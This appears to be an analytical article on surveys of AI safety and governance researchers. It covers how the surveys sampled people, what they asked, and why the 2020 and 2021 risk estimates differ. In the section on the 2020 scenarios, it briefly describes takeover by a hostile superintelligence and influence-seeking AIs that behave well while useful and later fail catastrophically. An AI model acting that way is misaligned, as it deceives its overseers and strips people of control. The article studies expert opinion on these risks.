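# Direct surveys of AI safety and alignment researchers

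## What is a direct survey of AI safety researchers, and which ones exist?

A direct survey of AI safety researchers is a questionnaire sent to people because they work on AI safety, which aims to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. The field includes technical work such as alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. It also includes governance research, which deals with the policies, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use AI. Researchers and organisations have published at least ten direct surveys since 2020, with between 19 and about 125 respondents each.

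Most figures on what "AI experts" think come from surveys of people other than AI safety researchers. The large academic surveys go to people who have published at the main machine learning conferences, whatever their subject, and opinion polls go to the general public. Other surveys cover effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and partly overlaps with the safety field. When the company AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers in early 2024, it ran a separate questionnaire for members of the movement who did no technical alignment work, and about 250 of them answered.

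A sample of conference authors is a poor guide to who works in AI safety. It leaves out policy analysts in government and independent researchers who publish on blogs, and it includes many people who have never worked on safety. Staff pages and publication lists give a person's employer and output, but rarely their age, their years in the field or how likely they think a catastrophe is, so researchers have to be asked about these directly.

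### Some survey terms

Suppose an organiser wants to know the average age of safety researchers, and copies 40 names from the staff pages of four laboratories. Those names are her *sampling frame*, the list of people she could ask. A researcher who works alone is not on the list, so reminders will not reach him. If she invites all 40 people and ten answer, the *response rate* (respondents divided by people invited) is 25%.

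Suppose half of the 40 are senior staff aged 45 and half are juniors aged 25, so the true average age is 35. The seniors are busier, so only two of them answer, compared with eight juniors, and the average age of those who answer is 29. The six-year difference is *non-response bias*, the error that arises when the people who did not answer differ from those who did. A low response rate does not cause this error by itself. If five seniors and five juniors had answered, the response rate would still have been 25%, but the average would have been 35.

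The organiser could instead use an *open call*, posting her questionnaire on a forum for anyone who thinks they qualify. If sixty people answer, she can't calculate a response rate, because she doesn't know whether 200 people read the post or 2,000. Readers also decide for themselves whether to take part, which is called *self-selection*. If she titles the post "How worried are you about AI?", worried readers are more likely to click than bored ones, so the results will overstate how worried the readership is.

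To measure opinions, organisers often use a *Likert scale*, a set of ordered answers. A respondent might see the statement "My laboratory publishes too little" and choose one of five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Analysts then turn the answers into numbers, but the numbering varies. A neutral answer is 0 on a scale from −2 to 2, and 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The difference between *mean* and *median* matters most for questions about probability. If five people put the chance of some disaster at 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 90%, the median, or middle answer, is 10%. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 24.4%, and most of it comes from the 90% answer.

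### The surveys and how they found their respondents

Most organisers started from a list of names. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote in August 2020 to 135 researchers, most of them at leading safety and governance organisations. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organisation. In May 2021 he wrote directly to two groups and reached five more through a contact at each. One contact posted the questionnaire in an 85-person chat channel and asked only those who fitted the description to reply, which is partly why his count of people invited is approximate. The think tank Rethink Priorities approached 229 people for its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. It believed they knew about "longtermist" AI governance, meaning governance concerned with humanity's long-run future.

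In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) surveyed experts about companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI that reaches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They chose sectors, then organisations within each sector, then individuals, and added some experts from outside those organisations. The organisers of the Meta Coordination Forum, a 2023 meeting with ties to the effective altruism movement, sent questions to 54 safety experts. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) compiled the longest list of experts for *Expert Survey*, a project of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), starting with the first authors of key papers in 105 areas of technical research.

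Other surveys drew on an existing group. Conjecture (2023), an AI safety company in London, surveyed its own employees. The Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders of work on extinction-level risks, surveyed its attendees in February 2026. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) recruited mainly from the attendees of a conference on safe and ethical AI, but also appealed on social media and searched for people who had written influential papers. Only AE Studio relied almost entirely on an open call. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports data from about 125 alignment researchers. The company does not seem to have repeated the survey.

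| Fieldwork | Organiser | Target group | Recruitment | Invited | Answered | Personal details published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | Prominent safety and governance researchers | Invitations | 135 | 75 (56%) | None in the public summary |
| May 2021 | Bensinger | People working on long-term AI risk | Invitations, partly through contacts at organisations | About 117 | 44 (about 38%) | Affiliation (optional), type of work |
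| October–November 2022 | Rethink Priorities | People who know longtermist AI governance | Invitations | 229 | 107 (47%) | None in the public description |
| April 2023 | Conjecture | Its own staff | Internal request | Not given | 23 | None |
| April–May 2023 | GovAI (Schuett and colleagues) | Experts on AGI safety and governance | Invitations | 92 | 51 (55%) | Gender, sector |
| 2023 | Meta Coordination Forum | Safety experts known to the organisers | Invitations | 54 | 19 (35%) | Type of work |
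| Early 2024 | AE Studio (Berg and colleagues) | Alignment researchers | Open call on two forums | Unknown | About 125 | Age, gender, politics, time in the field, role, employer, funding, personality |
| December 2024–March 2025 | IAPS (O'Brien and colleagues) | Technical safety and security researchers | Invitations, mainly to authors of key papers | 515 | 53 (10%) | Expertise, position, years of experience, type of organisation |
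| February 2026 | Summit on Existential Security | Attendees | Guest list | Not given | 59 agreed to publication | None |
| 2026 | Bo and colleagues | AI safety and ethics researchers | Conference attendees, plus open recruitment | Not given | 93 | Research area, region, education, sector, role, research involvement, years of experience |

The surveys collected about 650 completed questionnaires in total, but certainly from fewer than 650 people, because they approached some of the same organisations. The organisers contacted MIRI and the funder Open Philanthropy, for example, in 2020, in 2021 and again for the Meta Coordination Forum.

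### What the organisers asked about the person

Six of the ten surveys published either nothing about their respondents or only their employer and type of work. With some exceptions, the questionnaires asked for little more than this. Bensinger asked two questions about risk, then provided a box for affiliation and two tick boxes, one for technical safety research and one for governance or strategy. The public description from Rethink Priorities lists five topics, none of them about respondents' backgrounds. The closest the public summary of the 2020 survey comes to biographical information is a finding on whether people had changed their minds since their first year in the field.

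Schuett and colleagues asked for respondents' gender and sector. O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents four questions about themselves, all about their careers. Bo and colleagues asked about professional background in the most detail, even distinguishing research master's degrees from professional ones, but did not ask about age or gender. Of the ten surveys, AE Studio's is the only one with published ages and one of two with published data on gender.

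This is partly because most organisers wanted opinions and weren't particularly interested in demographics, and partly to protect anonymity. Schuett and colleagues published only summary figures for their demographic data so that nobody could trace answers back to individuals. The worry is reasonable because the group had 51 people, 33 of whom had agreed to be named in the paper, so a gender and a sector might be enough to identify someone.

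Surveys of AI researchers in general can report more detail. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) gives the ages of 541 AI researchers, about 60% of them between 26 and 35, and reports region of residence separately from region of origin. About 18% of the researchers lived in Asia, while 49% came from there. Bo and colleagues asked only for the country in which people mainly work, and 85 of their 93 respondents named one in North America or Europe. We can't tell how many of those 85 grew up somewhere else.

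### Three lesser-known surveys

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to tell funders which technical research is worth paying for. Respondents picked the fields they knew and rated areas within them from 1 to 5 on two statements. One was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The other was that $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to give each area a score out of 25.

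Research on how abilities emerge as models grow ranked first with a score of 21.25, but that score rests on only three ratings for importance and four for tractability. Oversight and monitoring of AI agents ranked fourth with 19.70, a more reliable result because it had nine ratings on each. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher for both importance and tractability, which O'Brien and colleagues read as broad optimism about what research can achieve. That is a low bar, because people rated areas within their own expertise, and few specialists consider their specialty unimportant or hopeless.

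None of the 20 areas under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy received the minimum of three ratings per statement required for the ranking. The organisers had written to 45 more experts in February 2025 to get more ratings in categories that had few. About half of the respondents held academic positions, and over a quarter did research in industry. The most common length of experience was five to ten years. The organisers' report uses the term "reliability and security" for the 105 areas, while the conference abstract of *Expert Survey* uses "safety and security".

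People who work on ethics are much better represented among the 93 respondents to the survey by Bo and colleagues, who deliberately defined the field broadly. The respondents included 32 technical researchers, 26 sociotechnical researchers (such as psychologists and social scientists), 25 people in governance and 10 in philosophy or ethical theory. Two thirds held a doctorate or were working towards one, 71% were in academia, and a third had two years' experience or less. Bo and colleagues wanted to know why safety research so rarely studies people directly, through interviews, experiments or fieldwork. Respondents from all four groups saw value in such studies, but the technical researchers tended to value them less and also collaborated less across disciplines. Self-selection could have affected the results, since people who already care about research on human beings are more likely to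 answer a questionnaire about it. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that problem for the 17 respondents who were also interviewed.

The Conjecture survey, by contrast, polled 23 colleagues at one company. The company asked how likely it was that a human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 70%, and a minority of low estimates pulled the mean down to 59%. A second question, which also covered deliberate misuse of AI, had a median of 80% and a mean of 71%. Nobody answered below 10% on either question. Neither question had a time limit, so respondents may have had different periods in mind, from this century to the next thousand years.

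Eighteen employees also estimated when AGI would arrive, using the criteria of the forecasting site Metaculus, and the most common answers were 2030 and 2035. Conjecture warns that the site's community forecast, then 2031, had probably influenced them. Many employees of an AI safety company took the job because they think the danger is serious, and they discuss it with one another every day, so their answers are good evidence only of views at Conjecture in April 2023.

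### Borderline cases

Some studies come close to being direct surveys but do not quite qualify. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covers 111 AI experts, including safety researchers, academics and industry professionals, so it is better suited to comparing these groups than to describing any one of them. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on 17 interviews with safety experts. The interviewer met more opposition than expected to the field's standard views, such as the view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. However, open conversations do not produce percentages that can be compared with the results of the other studies.

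*Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* mostly covers people who are entering the field or adjacent to it. Of the 61 respondents to a survey about an introductory safety course, the great majority planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next, and only two said they would seek funding.

The hardest case is a panel of 15 "alignment researchers" who answered the questions in *Community polls on alignment controversies II* before the organisers put them to readers of a forum. The panel includes the blogger Scott Alexander and the philosopher Jeff Sebo, neither of whom would be on a list of laboratory staff. When the organisers announced the polls, they promised a later report comparing the panel's answers with the readers'.

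## Which AI catastrophes did safety and governance researchers think most likely in 2020?

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reported which kinds of AI catastrophe 75 safety and governance researchers considered most likely. The researchers answered in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and the summary came out in June 2021, so "the 2020 survey" and "the 2021 survey" are the same one.

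The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI had described the original scenario, in which an AI system becomes vastly more capable than people and takes over. Critics had since attacked their account, and other writers had proposed alternatives, mostly in blog posts that were less detailed than a book and not peer reviewed. Clarke and colleagues thought it was no longer clear which scenarios experts found plausible. They hoped their survey would help researchers choose which scenarios to study next and help people with different views understand one another.

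The project grew out of AI Safety Camp, a programme for people new to the field, and a summer fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* report (2020) lists a $5,000 grant to Carlier for surveying experts on AI risk scenarios and for other safety projects.

Clarke and colleagues wrote to 135 people, and 75 replied, a response rate of 56%. Some worked at university centres: the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown, and Mila, a machine learning institute in Montreal. Others worked at MIRI, AI Impacts, the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Future of Life Institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Partnership on AI or Open Philanthropy. The organisers also added independent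 researchers. Bensinger wrote in the comments on his own 2021 survey, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, that these organisations had recommended the independents, and he quoted a condition for taking part, that people should "have taken time to form their own views about existential risk from AI".

### The five scenarios

The questionnaire defined an existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Such a catastrophe counted as "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This broad definition includes a future in which nobody dies but people use AI so poorly that humanity falls permanently and drastically short of what it could have achieved.

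Three of the five scenarios involve misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that its developers or users did not intend. In the "Superintelligence" scenario, named after Bostrom's 2014 book, a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world. Clarke and colleagues later thought the name was probably a mistake, because the book describes many scenarios and this is only the one most readers remember.

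Two more scenarios come from *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In one, developers accidentally train many AIs to seek influence. The AIs behave well as long as good behaviour keeps them in use, but once they are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future. In the other, AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post about the survey, *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, gives the example of a robot police officer that is programmed to reduce the crime rate and responds by making it as hard as possible to report a crime. As such systems take over more of society, the statistics look fine while people permanently lose some of their influence over the future.

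In the remaining two scenarios, humans do the damage deliberately. One is a war that would not have become an existential catastrophe without developments in AI, perhaps because AI had undermined nuclear deterrence. The other is intentional misuse of AI outside such a war. Terrorists might use AI to design a biological weapon, or a dictatorship might use it to detect and crush dissent so effectively that nobody can overthrow it. Anything else counted as "other scenarios".

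Respondents had to assume that an AI-caused existential catastrophe had happened, then divide the probability among its possible causes. Their answers are therefore conditional probabilities and don't show how likely respondents thought such a catastrophe was. For example, a researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and gives war a 20% share thinks there is a 2% chance of a catastrophic AI war. A colleague who gives war the same share but puts the chance of a catastrophe at 80% thinks there is a 16% chance. Clarke and colleagues asked about the total risk separately.

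### Similar averages and scattered answers

No single scenario stood out as the most likely. The median for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other". Alexander had expected war and misuse to be rated more likely than the more speculative scenarios, since people could destroy the world with the help of AI before a superintelligence existed.

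The six medians add up to between 72.5% and 80%. Medians can total less than 100% even when each person's probabilities for all possible causes total 100%, as an example with three people and three causes shows.

| | Superintelligence | War | Misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Ben | 10% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Carla | 10% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
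| Mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |

Each of the three people thinks one cause is much more likely than the others, and each person's probabilities add up to 100%. But they each favour a different cause, so each favoured cause gets one high estimate and two low ones, and its median is low. The medians add up to only 30%, which makes the group seem to find every cause unlikely, even though its members hold firm and incompatible views.

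In the survey, the medians for the three misalignment scenarios add up to 37.5% at most. But when Clarke and colleagues added up each respondent's own probabilities for the three, the median total was 50%. They concluded that misaligned AI was still a prevalent concern, but far from the only one.

The medians for separate scenarios can't be added to get a combined probability, though later readers have sometimes done this. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, for example, Martin estimated from the medians that war, misuse and "other" covered around 40% of the probability. A better figure is 50%, because a respondent who gives half of the probability to misalignment has half left for everything else.

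Individual answers varied widely. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more. For the superintelligence scenario, a quarter of the answers were 5% or lower, and a quarter were 20% or higher. Most respondents considered several scenarios unlikely: 96% gave a probability of 10% or less to at least one scenario, 89% to at least two and 64% to at least three. For probabilities of 5% or less, the figures were 77% for at least one scenario and 51% for at least two.

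Respondents had little confidence in their own estimates. Their median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (they had chosen their answers at random) to 6 (they were as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die).

Sixty-nine percent of respondents reported that they had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues warn that these respondents may still have believed Bostrom's argument but come to expect some other catastrophe first. Almost all of the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Someone who joined the field in 2014 may have known of one scenario and given it nearly all of the probability. If she later took other scenarios seriously, she would have had to give them some of that probability, even if she found the first one as plausible as ever.

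### Did the researchers really disagree?

Clarke and colleagues considered the disagreement among researchers their key result, but some of their evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Many respondents gave 10% or less to several scenarios, which shows that individuals thought some scenarios more likely than others, but not that they disagreed about which. If all 75 had given 30% to superintelligence, 30% to war and 10% to each of the other four options, they would have agreed completely, and each would still have rated at least three scenarios at 10% or less.

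The spread of the answers is better evidence. Clarke and colleagues calculated the mean absolute deviation, the average distance between an individual answer and the mean. It was 13 percentage points for the superintelligence scenario and between 9 and 18 points across all six options. For comparison, they imagined a field split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different option. Each option would then have a mean of 16.7% and a mean absolute deviation of about 28 points. The actual spread for superintelligence was a little under half of that, so the respondents were far from both consensus and total polarisation.

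It is harder to say how much of this spread was disagreement and how much was guesswork. A respondent with a confidence rating of 2 might answer 5% one day and 15% a few days later without having changed her mind. If 75 people guess like this, their answers will vary even if they share the same vague view. The organisers could have measured the guesswork by asking some respondents the same questions again a few weeks later, but they don't report doing so.

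If the disagreement was real, we would expect people who do similar work to give similar answers. Alexander, who had seen the unpublished full paper, found that people in government and policy worried slightly more about war and misuse, while people in technical work worried slightly more about misaligned AI. He put the difference at roughly 10% versus 15%, but said the graphs were hard to read. A gap of about five points suggests some real disagreement, but most of the variation must be within each group.

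Bensinger asked whether people who favoured one scenario also tended to favour particular others, which would point to schools of thought. Clarke replied with a table of correlations and said that only some pairs of scenarios were correlated, all weakly. Correlations between shares are difficult to interpret because a higher share for one scenario leaves less for the rest. With six equally variable options, the average correlation would be −0.2 even if there were no schools of thought.

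The list of options may also have affected the averages. Someone with no idea which scenario is most likely could reasonably give each of the six options 16.7%, and the means for the named scenarios are close to that, at 15% to 18%. Three of the six options involve misaligned AI, so an even split would give misalignment 50%, which is exactly the median total. Few respondents can have split the probability evenly, since 96% gave at least one scenario 10% or less. But people who are unsure may still stay closer to an even split than they would if they had to name the causes themselves. The averages might well have been different if Clarke and colleagues had merged Christiano's two scenarios or separated nuclear war from other wars.

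The survey is therefore good evidence that researchers had no consensus on how an AI catastrophe would happen. It is much weaker evidence that they thought the five scenarios equally likely, and it can't show how many researchers held firm, conflicting views.

### Objections and the organisers' replies

The scenarios were meant to be mutually exclusive, and some descriptions included exceptions to prevent overlap. Misuse, for example, excluded anything that happened in an AI-related war. But no such exception separated the superintelligence scenario from the one about influence-seeking AIs. If developers accidentally trained many AIs to seek influence, and one quickly outgrew the others and took over, the catastrophe would fit both descriptions fairly well. Two respondents who expected exactly the same future could therefore record it under different headings. Schuett acknowledged in a comment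 on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* that the separation of the scenarios was a known limitation.

The "other" option had similar problems. Clarke and colleagues noted that it had the highest median, and that most of the scenarios respondents described under it had never appeared in public. They saw this as a reason to look for more scenarios. Martin, who had access to all of these descriptions, lists themes such as fragile automated infrastructure, the gradual erosion of values and institutions, and AI-run bureaucracy without human oversight. Some respondents described a bad social order that nobody can change. But he also lists AIs that optimise the goals people gave them and cause unexpected harm, which is very close to the scenario about easy-to-measure goals. At least some of the 20% may therefore belong to a scenario already on the list.

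In answer to Bensinger's question about correlations, Clarke said that the organisers had asked people not to give an estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. He thought that the correlations could have been stronger without this rule. The threshold was low, but it probably kept out some pure guesses. It also means that different groups of people may have rated different scenarios, and the summary does not give the number of answers for each one.

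If every respondent divides 100% among six options, the six means must add up to 100%. The published means add up to at least 103%, with four means of 15%, one of 18% and one of 25% as the lowest combination that fits the figures. Rounding could only just account for the difference. More likely, the organisers left blank answers out of the averages instead of counting them as zero, or some respondents thought the scenarios overlapped and gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

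The definition of a catastrophe "due to AI" drew the most criticism. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* imagined a nuclear war destroying civilisation in 2050. Nobody had built AGI by then, but an aligned AGI would have prevented the war. Humanity could have avoided this catastrophe by developing AI differently, so it technically counts as due to AI. The organisers had meant to include such cases, but conceded that the instructions should have said so. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to include them. Schuett's best guess was that most participants never thought of the problem and that it probably did not distort the results much. Any who did think of it would have had to put this war under "other", because the war scenario covers only wars that developments in AI make worse.

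Another reader objected that the definition combined the dangers of too much AI and too little, which call for opposite responses. The organisers defended including both because, they argued, humanity could avoid both by making different decisions about AI. They wanted to know what respondents thought would go wrong, and left the question of what to do about it to other surveys.

In 2023 Maxime Riché, a reader of the survey, matched each scenario with a field of work and calculated that improving cooperation was about half as important as solving the hard version of the alignment problem. Clarke doubted that the results could support this, because respondents had been very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and a single field can reduce several risks. Better cooperation, for example, makes both war and misaligned AI less likely. Riché answered that uncertainty is no reason to discard the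 estimates unless better ones exist, and that it might even be a reason to spread effort across several fields. He has a point about spreading effort, which requires only that no scenario dominates, but calculating a ratio such as two to one requires much more precise estimates than these respondents believed they could give.

Clarke and colleagues acknowledged most of this. They wrote a separate document on the limitations of the design and said they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again. They believed their main findings held up, but advised readers to treat them cautiously, as one piece of evidence among many. They also recognised that their favourite recommendation, more detailed work on the scenarios, might fail. If researchers still disagreed after several attempts to clarify the issues, the issues might be very hard to clarify, but Clarke and colleagues thought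 there had been relatively few attempts so far.

### What the survey shows about the respondents

The public summary of the results leaves out the exact median for each named scenario, the comparison between policy and technical people that Alexander described, and the respondents' own descriptions of other scenarios, which are public only in Martin's paraphrase. Clarke and colleagues offered to share the full results with anyone who could explain why they needed them. They also wrote that they might publish them later, but they do not seem to have done so.

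The summary also gives little information about the respondents. The invitations went to a wide range of institutions, from a machine learning institute to a funder, but the summary does not give the number of respondents from each. Shortly before it came out, one of the organisers wrote in the comments on Bensinger's survey that 43 of the 75 respondents had named an employer, and only one of the 43 worked at MIRI. Bensinger noted that his own survey had gone to OpenAI and DeepMind, while this one had not. The organisations approached therefore did not include two of the leading AI companies with safety staff, even though the survey was meant to cover prominent researchers.

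The published results do not include respondents' gender, age or country. The only geographical clue is that the twelve organisations named in the summary were all based in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

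## Why did two surveys of similar researchers give such different risk estimates?

In the 2020 questionnaire, Clarke and colleagues also asked about total risk, meaning the likelihood of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any point in time. Respondents gave a mean of 23% and a median of 10%, but Clarke and colleagues left these results out of their public summary. Nine months later, in May 2021, Bensinger surveyed 44 people, many from the same organisations, about the narrower danger from AI systems that don't do what the people deploying them wanted. Their mean was 40% and their median 30%.

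The 2020 estimates should have been higher if the two groups had held the same views and understood the questions as intended. The 2020 question covered misaligned AI, war, misuse and anything else that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently, so someone who sees a 40% chance that misaligned AI will ruin the future must see at least a 40% chance that AI will ruin it in any of these ways.

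A like-for-like comparison makes the gap even larger. The median respondent to *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* put half of the probability of an AI catastrophe on the three scenarios with misaligned AI. Half of 23% is about 12%, less than a third of Bensinger's 40%. The 12% is rough, because people who think a catastrophe is likely may also blame misalignment more often, and some of the "other" scenarios involved misalignment too. But Clarke, who already had the 2020 answers, seems to have expected something similar. Before Bensinger published his results, Clarke predicted a median of 5% on both questions, half of the 2020 median.

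### Bensinger's two questions

Bensinger ran his survey partly to test a prediction he had made in 2017 about what safety researchers believed. He had quoted the prediction during an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he criticised an analysis that gave a low probability to one class of AI risk scenarios.

*Existential risk from AI survey results* reports answers to two questions about the same outcome, that "the overall value of the future will be drastically less than it could have ...". In the first question, respondents estimated the probability that this would happen because of "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". In the second, they estimated the probability that it would happen because of "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

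Bensinger explained in a note that the first question compared our future with that of a similar world that puts a huge effort into technical safety research. Respondents could imagine 10,000 top researchers, simulated on computers, working together for 200 years of their own time before anyone builds AGI. The answer is the probability that our future turns out drastically worse than that world's.

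The two probabilities can differ a lot. One respondent answered 20% to the first question and 90% to the second, because they thought enough technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. Another pointed out that the builders of AGI might ignore the research's recommendations. A third answered 10% to the first and 5% to the second, reasoning that such a vast research effort might also prevent disasters unrelated to misalignment, such as nuclear war.

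Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and Open Philanthropy passed the questionnaire on to colleagues who worked on long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work. The total of 117 recipients is uncertain, partly because of the large chat channel at OpenAI. In addition, the CHAI contact gave a number from memory, and the FHI contact thought that five to eight of the people he had written to might not qualify. Leaving out all eight would raise the response rate only from 38% to 40%.

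Of the 44 respondents, 27 named an employer, and none named DeepMind. The other 17 left the box empty, so we can't tell whether anyone at DeepMind answered.

### What the 44 respondents answered

The mean was about 30% on the first question and 40% on the second, and the medians were 20% and 30%. Among the answers Bensinger quoted, one respondent gave about 2% for both questions and another gave 98% and 96%. Many respondents said their numbers were unstable or might change if they thought longer.

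Bensinger had predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would put more than 10% on a claim close to his first question. Nineteen respondents named one of these employers and described themselves as technical or strategy researchers, and only 11 of them (58%) gave more than 10%. Of the 15 technical researchers, 10 (67%) did. Bensinger thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but also that he should have been less confident.

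The prediction came closer than these figures suggest. At least two of the technical researchers, one at FHI and one at CHAI, answered exactly 10%, just missing the threshold. If Bensinger had written "10% or more", at least 12 of the 15 technical researchers (80%) would have met it. The result for all 19 would still have fallen short, at 13 or slightly more. The wording makes such a difference because the sample was small and 10% was a popular answer.

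In *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* (2021), Bensinger invited readers to guess the answers before he published them. One reader guessed the mean for each organisation.

| Employer named | First question: guess | First question: actual mean | Second question: guess | Second question: actual mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11% | 13% | 15% | 21% |
| FHI | 7% | 19% | 11% | 27% |
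| Open Philanthropy | 6% | 16% | 8% | 35% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 15% | 39% | 18% | 39% |
| MIRI | 50% | 70% | 60% | 80% |

All ten guesses were too low. The reader correctly expected MIRI's staff to be the most pessimistic by far, but underestimated how worried people elsewhere were. Another forecaster predicted that the survey would give too much weight to MIRI, and guessed that its staff would make up about a quarter of the respondents. Only five of the 27 respondents who named an employer worked there, yet the mean on the first question was about twice his forecast of 14%.

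### Two more estimates from 2020

Clarke announced the 2020 figures in a comment on Bensinger's results, along with answers to two other questions. One added a time limit to the original question. The other was about a world in which safety and governance received no further money or work from people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or "rationality", an online community devoted to clearer reasoning.

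| Probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI (2020) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Within the next 50 years | 12% | 5% |
| At any point in time | 23% | 10% |
| At any point, with no further work from these communities | 32% | 25% |

About half of the average risk therefore lay more than 50 years away. Neither Bensinger's questions nor the main 2020 estimate had a time limit, so time limits can't explain the gap between their results. But his 40% isn't comparable to a forecast for the next few decades, which would leave out any later risk.

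The third row shows how useful respondents thought their own communities were. On average, they expected the work to lower the risk by nine percentage points, from 32% to 23%. Most of them did this work for a living, so they had an incentive to think it mattered. Bensinger's first question was nearly the reverse, since it concerned the benefit of doing vastly more research instead of the harm of stopping. His respondents thought there was a 30% chance that an enormous effort, with 10,000 researchers working for 200 years, would have changed the outcome. If both groups were right, humanity would gain much more from an expansion on that scale than it would lose if the field disappeared.

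### How much of the gap was due to MIRI?

Five of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the 2020 survey. Those five averaged 80% on the second question, which raised the overall mean.

First, assume that nobody who left the employer box empty worked at MIRI. The 44 answers then consist of five with a mean of 80% and 39 others. For the overall mean to be 40%, the other 39 must average about 35%. Now suppose that MIRI staff had made up 2% of the sample, roughly as in 2020:

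0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 35% ≈ 36%

The mean falls from 40% to 36%, so MIRI's larger share accounts for about a quarter of the 17-point gap between the two surveys (40% against 23%).

The assumption may be wrong, because some of the 17 people who named no employer may have worked at MIRI and preferred not to say so. The 17 averaged 45% on the second question, compared with 28% for people who named an employer other than MIRI. If MIRI's share among the 17 was the same as among the other respondents, about three of them worked there. If those three also averaged 80%, the 36 respondents not from MIRI would average 31% and the reweighted mean would be about 32%, so MIRI would explain nearly half of the gap. But the 17 could also include people who had just left OpenAI and had no new employer to name. MIRI's share in 2020 is uncertain too, because 32 of that survey's 75 respondents did not name an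 employer.

This explanation isn't enough, even on the assumption most favourable to it. Excluding respondents from MIRI and those with no stated employer leaves 22 people, with a mean of 28% and a median of 26%, which Bensinger found surprisingly high. The mean is still above the 2020 figure of 23%, and the median is more than twice the 2020 figure of 10%, even though the question was narrower.

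MIRI's staff made up 15% of the people Bensinger wrote to and 19% of those who named an employer, a difference of about one person from what their share of the recipients would lead us to expect. Their larger share therefore came mostly from whom he wrote to, rather than from a greater willingness to respond.

### Other differences between the groups

Only MIRI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy were on both lists. The other eight organisations on the 2020 list were smaller or more varied, and Bensinger thought this meant the 2020 sample had fewer AI researchers and more people from organisations that didn't treat AGI as their top priority. If those people worried less about AI, they would have lowered the 2020 average. Clarke and colleagues haven't published their results by employer, so outsiders can't check this.

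Only Bensinger approached OpenAI, but that cannot have raised his figures. Its staff had the lowest mean of the five employers named, at 21%, so the gap between the surveys would have been wider without them. On his second question, respondents at the three organisations other than MIRI that both surveys approached averaged 27%, 35% and 39%, all above the 2020 mean for AI risk as a whole. Unless staff there were also unusually pessimistic in 2020, something other than the choice of organisations must have raised the numbers.

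The surveys also had different eligibility rules. Bensinger's required work on long-term AI topics, and the 2020 survey's required independent views. He guessed that his rule let in more alignment researchers who had never thought much about forecasting, while the 2020 rule let in more people who had spent a day on a careful forecast but mainly worked on something else, such as biosecurity. It is hard to say which group would be more pessimistic. A technical researcher may know the unsolved problems better, but someone who has made a career of them has probably already decided they are serious.

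Questionnaire length can also affect who completes a survey. Bensinger's had only two main questions, and he suspected that it reached busier or less interested people who would have abandoned a long one. Such people might worry less, which would make the gap harder to explain. However, the longer questionnaire had the higher response rate, 56% compared with 38%.

Bensinger noticed that the respondents with the highest risk estimates left far more substantive comments than the others, and he didn't know why. If worried people are more willing to write comments, they may also be more willing to answer the survey. This could have raised the averages in both surveys, but it could have raised Bensinger's more because his response rate was lower.

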